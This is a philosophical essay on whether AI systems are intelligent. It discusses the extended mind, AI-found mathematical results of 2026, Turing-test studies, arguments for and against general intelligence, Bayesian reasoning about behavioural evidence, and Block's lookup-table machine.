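Both arguments assume that the intelligence must be either in the machine or in the people behind it. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that it can belong to a person and a tool together. In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers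 argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If a process would count as cognitive when it happened in the head, they say, it should also count when part of it happens outside. They include the notebook because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there, so their argument does not extend to every object a person uses.

Edwin Hutchins (1995) came to a related view in *Cognition in the Wild* by studying how navigation teams on a US Navy ship fix its position near land. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks, another records them, and another draws the lines on a chart. The team and its instruments work out the position, and no member does it alone. De Prony's workshop produced its tables in much the same way. Hutchins thought that early AI researchers had mistaken the workings of a system like this, in which people manipulate written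 symbols, for those of a single mind.

The standard objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. They accept that tools affect thinking and that thinkers affect their tools, a relation they call coupling, but deny that coupling makes the tool part of the thinking. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010) opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician.

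A supporter of the extended mind can answer that the whole system thinks, not the pencil by itself, just as a single neuron doesn't think by itself. But this doesn't settle whether the machine itself is intelligent.

If a mathematician and a language model form one intelligent system, it can still matter whether the model would be intelligent without the mathematician. Unlike Otto's notebook, which does nothing unless Otto uses it, an AI agent can keep working on its own for days.

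Wiltsche and Archer's *AI is not artificial* offers a variant that depends less on the individual user. They argue that language, mathematics and code let structures of thought exist outside the people who produce them, and that AI extends this process. They accept the common reaction to chatbots, that something intelligent is going on but that it is not thinking as people do it. Their account describes the puzzle well, but it makes it hard to say who or what is intelligent.

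### Elliptic curves: people had the technique

New mathematics is a good test of the argument against the machine's intelligence, because a proof that nobody had found cannot simply be a copy. The result depends on what people must have supplied for the argument to hold. If they must have supplied the answer, one new theorem refutes the argument. If they must have supplied the method, the argument still holds wherever a machine applies a human technique. If they need only have supplied definitions, known theorems and examples of good proofs, no result could count against the argument, but every human mathematician has been given the same things.

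The argument is strongest for the 2026 records for elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and number theorists look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are both fractions. A line through two such solutions usually meets the curve at a third, so a few solutions generate many more. The rank of the curve is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest. Curves of high rank are very hard to find.

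In August 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31. The previous advance had taken people 18 years, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the record in days. In October, the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32. theHigherGeometer (2026) posted its equation, which has coefficients of 71 and 106 digits. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes the searches behind the new records as AI-assisted and traces their technique to work by Elkies in 2006.

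People had the method, and the machine's most visible contribution was speed. Halpern warns that speed overawes us, much as still pictures shown fast enough look like movement. The division of labour also resembles the one Babbage planned, in which a mathematician chooses the approach and a machine carries it out. The argument that offloading counts in favour of the machine's intelligence is too hasty, since it would credit Claude with intelligence merely because the search was hard for people.

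### Navier–Stokes: people had part of the method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

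Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains how much of the strategy was human. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built flows that blow up by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. The outside force was smooth for each layer but became rough when they added the layers together, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, found a proof with a smooth force in 88 hours. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, said that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

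How far the agents had to go from there is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using the same strategy, with much help from AI models, and had already solved the corresponding problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's coding assistant and asked whether the company's model had trained on them. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents saw the work before its release, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Buckmaster says he is not accusing anyone.

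Whether the model learned from the drafts matters a great deal for credit but less for the argument against the machine's intelligence. Even if it had learned from every draft, it could not have copied a proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations, because Buckmaster and Alpöge did not have one. They had a proof for Euler and an unverified one for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, and AI models had helped to produce both. The two sides dispute how large the missing step was, but by both accounts machines supplied it.

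The agents' work cannot have been anything close to blind search, even though 10,000 of them working for 88 hours put in about a century of agent time. Live Science reports that they produced about 130 billion tokens. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows a trillion different four-word sequences, so 130 billion tokens would not be enough to write out even those. Something the model had learned must have steered the agents towards promising steps.

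The sceptic can reply that this guidance came from human texts, and the cultural-technology view offers the strongest version of that reply. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...*, reports that mathematicians still found the proof nearly incomprehensible two weeks after the announcement, which seems to count against the claim that the intelligence in it was really theirs. But traders don't need to understand a market price either, and Farrell and colleagues could say that the proof draws on the knowledge of many people, none of whom had all of it. One weakness of the comparison is that traders change a price by acting on what they know, whereas nobody was supplying the missing step while the agents looked for it.

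### Invariant subspaces: nobody had the answer

When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace of the rotation. Every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space has an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem is whether the same is true in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, for every linear transformation that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor. The subspace must be closed, and the zero vector and the whole space do not count.

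Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, but the problem remained open for Hilbert spaces. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a positive answer for Hilbert spaces, then withdrew their paper when a gap emerged within days. Enflo also argued for a positive answer in 2023, but other mathematicians never validated his proof.

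The answer to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", which constructs a transformation with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. An internal Claude model found the argument on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the writing. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) independently rebuilt the formal version. The formal version passed three proof checkers, and the auditors confirmed that its statement matches the Hilbert-space problem.

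Claude built on a construction it read on 5 November, from a result that OpenAI had published in October. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which every transformation that commutes with the original one must preserve. Ruling these out is a more modest goal than ruling out invariant subspaces, because a transformation can have invariant subspaces without having hyperinvariant ones. Both constructions assemble an infinite-dimensional transformation from finite blocks. OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with the transformation, whereas Claude's links copies of the same block through small perturbations. That change extended the argument from hyperinvariant subspaces to invariant ones.

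Nobody had this answer to give the machine, and the best-known recent human attempts pointed to the opposite conclusion. The nearest source of the method was another company's AI research. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that OpenAI has listed no human authors on any of its mathematical results since May. The argument against the machine's intelligence therefore works only if it is enough that people supplied general materials. By that standard, Cowen, Gallardo and Enflo would not be intelligent either, because they also learned their mathematics from others.

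The idea that intelligence belongs to the person and the tool together also fits this case poorly, since people seem to have joined in mainly after the model had found the argument. It better fits the work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he had solved using Claude. According to Quanta Magazine, the result seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Yet Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". If one partner can outpace the other, it makes sense to assess them separately, even when they work together.

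### What defenders of the argument against can still say

One option is to appeal to authorship. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans and says that AI "may obscure, but does not replace" the human labour behind a result. The mathematician Tim Gowers replied that an OpenAI model used some highly non-trivial human mathematics to disprove the unit distance conjecture in geometry, but nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, and he thinks nobody should.

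The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that an author has traditionally been someone who had the idea, wrote the text, takes responsibility for mistakes and would be embarrassed by them, and can answer questions about the work. A machine could have the idea without being able to take responsibility for it. Someone can therefore sign the declaration and still accept that Claude found the counterexample. Bylines are no better as evidence, because companies assign them differently. OpenAI signs such papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude, and Google DeepMind names its researchers.

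Defenders can also point out, correctly, that people chose the problems, built and paid for the systems, and decided that the answers were worth having. So the machines didn't do mathematics without people. But a doctoral student may also work on a problem a supervisor chose, in a department that others built and fund, and we don't conclude that the student's proof took no intelligence.

Their most promising reply is that finding a proof, even a new one, is not enough for intelligence, because the machine lacks something else, such as understanding or goals of its own. That may be right, but to show it they would need a criterion for intelligence and evidence that the machine doesn't meet it, and the fact that people handed over the task provides neither.

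## Inferring intelligence from behaviour

People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, and it seems fair to judge machines the same way, although a machine's behaviour may have causes that nobody has to consider in a person. Much of the dispute over today's language models is about how much this possibility weakens behaviour as evidence of intelligence.

### Turing's imitation game

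Turing introduced the best-known behavioural test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He began with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. He then asked whether a digital computer could take over one of the parts, with a human in the other. Interrogators may ask about anything, and the machine plays well if they cannot reliably pick out the human. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan.

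Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He did not define intelligence as success at the game. As Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?*, Turing's paper hardly uses the words "intelligence" and "intelligent" outside its title. Nor did Turing treat failure as proof that a machine cannot think. He accepted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and such a machine could easily lose the game.

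Turing also set no pass mark, though he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He claimed that the game is a reasonable way to judge a machine, and compared it to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

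### Machines that pass

Language models now pass the Turing test in its standard form. An earlier, easier version gave an ambiguous result. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each participant talk to a single partner for five minutes and decide whether it was human. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of conversations, compared with 67 per cent for real people.

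The same researchers then ran a three-party test, in which the interrogator compares a human and a machine directly. They released the first results in March 2025 and published them with a replication as Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

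The researchers gave some models only a minimal prompt, with instructions that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona prompt, with instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives each system's win rate, or how often interrogators picked it over the real person as the human.

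| System and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | Not tested |
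| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

ELIZA did not reach a win rate near 50 per cent, which suggests that the interrogators were not simply guessing. In both groups, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human more often than they picked the actual human. The 15-minute games were a replication with 205 new participants, who exchanged nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and interrogators still could not reliably identify the human.

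Across both groups, the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the result, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into the model. This fits Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, which requires only that some set of background conditions brings out reliable success. But a model that needs the persona prompt may lack a second ability. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be worse at working out what that takes.

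The interrogators mostly did not test the abilities Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing. They took ignorance as a sign of humanity, and verdicts based on it were among the most accurate. A witness that answered a question about fluid flow with a new theorem would therefore be identified immediately as a machine. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

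Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems. They reject the idea that the models won by tricks alone, since a winning model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the result is trivial. But the real people, unlike the winning models, were not coached to play a character. And with the minimal prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system. A test that gives those two systems similar scores is a poor measure of intelligence, though it may measure something about conversation.

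### Whether the verdict belongs to the judge

Rapaport accepts that language models have passed some Turing tests but denies that this makes them intelligent. He says they pass with credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and take their partner at face value, but fail with incredulous judges, typically experts, who probe for weaknesses. Jones and Bergen found that participants who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting the machine. This is only weak evidence against Rapaport, because Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts.

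He argues more generally that the test reveals how people respond to a machine. He compares the test to a television cooking competition, in which the winner depends on the judges' tastes as well as on the food. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Rapaport's practical concern is that people already treat chatbots as intelligent and trust them too readily, so he thinks judges should lean towards scepticism.

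Rapaport maintains that how a system produces its output is irrelevant to the judge's verdict, but this is in tension with his own criteria. He lists eighteen features that an incredulous judge should look for, and several concern what happens inside the system. For example, he concedes that language models seem to draw inferences and revise their beliefs, but objects that they have no separate module for this. If only output matters, the missing module should not count against them. If it does count, intelligence is not just a matter of the judge's verdict, and there is a fact about the machine that behaviour can be evidence of.

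### The case for general intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent recent argument from behaviour. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, they argue that it does. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and refine it to sufficient breadth and depth of ability. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them.

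They do not say exactly how much is sufficient. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the article at length, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it "despite superhuman ability at calculations". On this view, a theorem-proving language model differs from the calculator because it can also write programs, translate letters and discuss the law.

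The argument is an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash and a fever. We credit other people with intelligence because it best explains what they say and how they solve problems. No single observation is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates. Language models now provide the same kinds of evidence, often more of it than we ask of any individual. Chen and colleagues conclude that, to be consistent, we should credit the models with intelligence too.

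They also exclude some demands that no human meets. Johnson, in UC San Diego's account of the article, reports that general intelligence on their view does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
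- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues placed the leading models of early 2026 in the first two tiers. There was good reason at the time not to place them higher. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion among readers of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor quoted a new paper on AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The paper warned that the right expert could easily have solved any of them, and that people had probably found even the apparently new answers years before. Another contributor wrote that there was no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any.

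By December that prediction had failed. The Navier–Stokes proof and the counterexample for invariant subspaces settled questions on which leading specialists had worked for decades. In mathematics, these results reach the third tier if solving such a problem counts as a revolutionary breakthrough. If a revolutionary breakthrough has to be a new theory that changes how scientists think across a whole field, as Darwin's did, it is too early to say. The results also don't show equal depth in fields where no program can check the answer. But Chen and colleagues' conclusion does not depend on the third tier, since hardly any humans reach it either.

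Their definition attracted objections before anyone questioned the evidence. *Turing cycles (2026)* criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which has its own history as a term. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that they define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it biased to require some of those abilities, such as control of movement. Story is right that this is inconsistent, but they could fix it by listing the domains that matter and defending the list. The more serious objections are to inferring intelligence from behaviour.

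### Is it biased to ask how a system was made?

Chen and colleagues think it is unfair to hold machines to a standard that we don't apply to people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that how something was made is relevant evidence, and that using it is not bias. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If they learned that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit, and that some might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, a good answer from a person without a phone is strong evidence of intelligence, because we know roughly how people produce such answers. Engineers built language models to produce text like ours, so a good answer from one is weaker evidence of intelligence.

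Maudlin adds that his point does not depend on biology. He would draw the inference more readily for a silicon-based alien, which presumably evolved, than for a computer.

Maudlin is right that a fair judge uses all the available evidence, including a machine's training. This is compatible with the earlier conclusion that where an ability came from does not determine who has it now, because a system's origin can be evidence about how it works without settling what abilities it has.

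His fruit example also suggests a way to address this weakness. A shopper who suspects a fake can cut it open or plant the seeds, because makers of fake fruit copy only the appearance of real fruit. By analogy, testers should look for behaviour that imitating human text would be unlikely to produce. Maudlin does not go this far. When another commenter asked whether good enough results could ever persuade him by themselves, he said no, because an imagined machine that only looks up stored replies could match any output. This shows that output can never prove intelligence, but output could still make intelligence much more probable, just as the apples in Maudlin's example offered evidence without proof.

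### Fool's gold and stage magic

The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the inference altogether. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, he first argues that Chen and colleagues' definition is circular because it explains intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks, and "cognitive" commonly means requiring intelligence. They can avoid this by defining a cognitive task as one that people do by thinking, but then, as with the offloading argument, it doesn't follow that a machine that does one is intelligent.

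Feser also objects that the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry. A miner who defined gold as a yellow metal could not use that definition to prove he had found gold and not pyrite. A proper definition would state the essence of intelligence, which Feser takes to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He regards skill in mathematics or language as only a consequence of that ability.

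The gold example does not fully support Feser. People told gold from pyrite for thousands of years before anyone knew what gold essentially is. Gold bends under a hammer, for instance, while pyrite shatters. Feser is right that colour alone is not enough to identify gold, and sounding human in a chat may likewise not be enough to show intelligence. But a definition based on clear cases can be good enough if there are tests that give different results for the real thing and the imitation.

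Feser denies that any such test is needed, because he thinks we already know the answer. We know that a stage magician's act is not real magic, however astonishing it is, because sleight of hand is not the right kind of method. He thinks that computers likewise can only simulate intelligence, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He therefore considers it as silly to look for the best explanation of a chatbot's answers as it would be to look for the best explanation of a conjuring trick.

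Everyone agrees that sleight of hand is not magic, but people disagree about whether a physical process can amount to grasping a meaning. Neurons also respond to the physical properties of the signals that reach them. If that ruled out understanding, it would rule it out in humans too, unless human thought involves more than the physical workings of the brain. Feser believes it does. Readers who agree may find his argument convincing, but for everyone else it assumes what is in dispute.

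### Are both of them black boxes?

In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects instead that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two equal black boxes and compare only their outputs. Vannacci argues that we derived the concept of intelligence from humans, and that no one can explain human thought without it. But people designed language models, and their operating principle, the statistical prediction of tokens, is known. In Vannacci's view, that principle is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence. Establishing intelligence in a machine would require evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

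No machine could meet Vannacci's criterion, because everything a machine does comes from some mechanism. If we applied the criterion to people, a complete theory of the brain would prove that nobody had ever been intelligent. Vannacci could answer that humans are exempt because they are the standard example of intelligence, but a criterion that applies only to machines needs a defence, which the letter does not give.

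Token prediction also probably explains less than Vannacci thinks. A model produces both nonsense and proofs by predicting tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why it produced one rather than the other. Rapaport makes a similar point about himself. If someone asked what he was doing, "firing neurons" would be a true answer, but he was also writing an essay. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* piece, as saying that researchers "do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

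Part of the objection still holds. When a stranger gives a good answer, there are few plausible explanations other than intelligence, but a language model could always have given the same answer because its training text contained something very similar.

### One answer, two sources

Probability theory shows how the same behaviour can be strong evidence in one case and weak in another. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

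odds after = odds before × P(behaviour if intelligent) / P(behaviour if not intelligent)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a behaviour if the machine is intelligent, divided by its probability if the machine is not. Behaviour that is equally probable in both cases has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change how likely it is that the machine is intelligent. A calculator's correct sums are an example, because circuits with no intelligence would produce them just as reliably.

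Suppose a hidden writer types a clear and correct explanation of why steel ships float. In one case the writer is a stranger without books or a phone, and in the other it is a language model trained on human text. "Intelligent" here means able to reason about unfamiliar problems in many subjects. The numbers are invented, and both cases start from a 50 per cent probability that the writer is intelligent, so that only the evidence differs.

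| | Stranger | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this answer if intelligent | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of this answer if not intelligent | 1% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 80 | 1.6 |
| Probability of intelligence before the answer | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of intelligence after the answer | 99% | 62% |

A stranger who cannot reason about why ships float will rarely give a good explanation, but an unintelligent language model might well produce one, since people have written about floating ships many times. The judge applies the same rule to both and is not biased against the machine.

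More answers of the same kind would add little, because a model that could reproduce one textbook explanation without understanding it could probably reproduce the others too. Ten answers would multiply the odds by about 110 (1.6¹⁰) only if each were independent evidence. Chen and colleagues are right that evidence accumulates, but it does so much faster when each new test could expose a different weakness.

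To close the gap, testers need behaviour that would be improbable without intelligence. Suppose they invent a physical puzzle after the model's training has ended, and the answer appears in no text. If an intelligent system would solve it 60 per cent of the time and an unintelligent one 2 per cent of the time, a correct solution has a likelihood ratio of 30. If this success is independent of the first answer, the two together raise the odds of intelligence to 48 to 1, or a probability of 98 per cent. A sceptic who started at 1 per cent would now be at about 33 per cent, and another independent success of the same kind would raise this to about 94 per cent.

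The 2 per cent is hard to justify because it has to cover every unintelligent route to success, including a leaked answer and blind search. Harding and Sharadin proposed rewording problems, which helps to expose memorised answers. Determined opponents can reveal other weaknesses. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, cites programs that played Go at a superhuman level but had missed a fundamental feature of the game, which left them open to attack.

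Researchers can also gather evidence from inside the model. If they suspect that a model solves a problem by a certain procedure, they can alter the internal state that should hold an intermediate result and see whether the answer changes as predicted. A contributor to Leiter Reports who works on these questions considers such evidence more useful than asking whether models merely interpolate between their training examples, because with so much varied data it is hard to say what counts as interpolation. This evidence can count for or against a model, and the same contributor mentions studies that found models lacked a systematic picture of their subject.

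The formula also shows where the three critics differ. Maudlin thinks that knowing how a machine was built should lower both the starting probability that it is intelligent and the weight given to its good answers. He can still change his mind as better evidence arrives, although he says that output alone will never be enough. Vannacci in effect sets the likelihood ratio at 1 for all behaviour, on the grounds that token prediction explains it equally well without intelligence. Feser starts with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

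Vannacci's position conflicts with what some sceptics said before the mathematical results of 2026, that a mere predictor of text would never produce an original proof. If they were right, an original proof was unlikely without intelligence, and so was a fair test of it. Anyone who now says that token prediction was always enough to explain such proofs has to give up the earlier claim. They can still be right, but they need to explain how an unintelligent predictor of text finds proofs that nobody had written.

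### When behaviour counts as evidence at all

Some researchers want a stricter rule because people attribute minds too readily. In the 1960s, users grew attached to ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own words back into questions. Critics conclude from such cases that behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is some theoretical reason to think the system could have it. Rushing calls this rule the overattribution heuristic. For Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, one such theoretical reason would be "grounding", a connection between a system's words and the things they refer to. They argue that if a model has no grounding, its fluent conversation is no evidence that it understands.

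This caution breaks the laws of probability if it is stated as the simple rule that failures count against an ability but successes never count for it. If a failure would make a judge less confident in the ability, a success must make the judge more confident, because the judge's confidence before the test is an average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is.

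Rushing shows that a more careful version also goes wrong, because it implies that failing a test is evidence that the theoretical feature is present. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that understanding requires grounding, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of being grounded, and that a grounded system has a 40 per cent chance of understanding. The overall chance of understanding is then 20 per cent. Suppose also that grounded systems that pass a language test have an 80 per cent chance of understanding.

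The heuristic requires that passing the language test leave the overall chance of understanding at 20 per cent when nobody knows whether the system is grounded. A grounded system that passes has an 80 per cent chance of understanding, so the overall chance can be 20 per cent only if the chance of grounding falls to 25 per cent. Passing the test therefore halves the probability that the system's words connect to the world, and failing it must raise that probability. This is absurd, because the critics value grounding for helping to produce competent language.

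A defender might retreat to the claim that behaviour is only very weak evidence. Rushing argues that this either repeats the mistake or implies that sophisticated behaviour is very common. He recommends dropping the heuristic and revising our theories of what causes intelligent behaviour in light of what AI systems do.

He is right about the heuristic as a general rule, but the second half of his dilemma is less damaging for language models. Fluent conversation is rare in nature but very common among systems trained on vast amounts of human conversation, so one can consistently treat a model's fluency as weak evidence of intelligence. This reasoning does not cover a model's solutions to problems that defeated every expert, because such solutions were not common in its training text. A judge who discounts them as heavily as fluent conversation needs a separate reason.

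## How right answers can come without intelligence

A right answer is poor evidence of intelligence if the machine already had it stored. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine with a stored reply to everything anyone could type. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

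### Block's look-up table machine

Block's argument has five steps:

1. A test lasts a fixed time, say an hour, and people can type only so much in an hour. The number of possible conversations is therefore enormous but finite.
2. A large team of programmers goes through all of them. For every remark an interrogator might make at any point, the team writes one sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.
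3. The team puts the replies in a table. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds the conversation so far and types the reply stored next to it.
4. The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types, so it passes the test.
5. All it ever does is find matching entries. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

He concludes that no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

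A test longer than an hour only needs a larger table. Programmers could in principle also write a table for a robot instead of a typed conversation, because sensors that register a limited amount of detail can receive only finitely many sequences of input in a given time. Block answers the possible objection that a fair test would have no time limit by replying that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

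He denies intelligence only to systems whose processing is as elementary as the table's. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently. He also rejects the idea that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. A machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, he says, just as children have theirs even though their parents produced them.

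Block supports his view with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who saw only one board might think Jones was a genius, but would change their mind on learning how he chose his moves. Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that mislead in this way.

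### The size of the table

Suppose a test consists of twenty questions, and the interrogator has a million sensible options for each. Each of the 10⁶ possible first questions can be followed by 10⁶ possible second questions, which makes 10¹² conversations of two questions. For twenty questions there are (10⁶)²⁰ = 10¹²⁰ conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

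| Questions | Conversations to prepare for | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | A million stored replies |
| 2 | 10¹² | More than twice the number of parameters in LLaMa-3.1-405B (about 4 × 10¹¹) |
| 14 | 10⁸⁴ | 10,000 for every atom |
| 20 | 10¹²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ for every atom |

Even these figures are low for a real conversation. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's test. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) allows messages of up to 500 characters and arrives at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

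No physical system can therefore pass an open-ended test by storage alone. Each parameter in LLaMa-3.1-405B is a single number, but even if each could hold a whole reply, the model would run out of room on the second question. It could not have been looking up its replies in a complete table, yet when it was given the persona prompt, Jones and Bergen's interrogators could not reliably tell it from a real person.

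The arithmetic does not rule out a smaller store of replies to likely remarks, combined with tricks for the rest. Block suggests such a hybrid, using some of ELIZA's tricks, and points out that real people also ramble and lose track of the conversation. McDermott answers that nobody has come close to making one that works, and that without the exhaustive table, a designer has to solve the hard problems of language and knowledge that the table was meant to avoid. His answer is convincing if interrogators probe widely, but less so if they make small talk, as most of them did in Jones and Bergen's games.

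Block's main reply to the arithmetic is that his argument doesn't require anyone to be able to build the machine. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute such a claim. He is right about that, but a machine that can't be built gives us no reason to distrust real ones. His argument therefore shows that sensible behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence, though it can still be evidence of it.

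### Ruling out storage by a limit on size

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts Block's logical point but thinks a test can exclude the lookup table in practice. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) begins with the problem that a judge sees only a few conversations but wants to know about all the others.

He compares this to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If enough darts land on red, most of the board is probably red. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it will handle more than three-quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random is less than *e*^(−*k*/16). This is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. A machine that does this well can almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, and a table covering half of them would be nearly as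 impossible as the full one.

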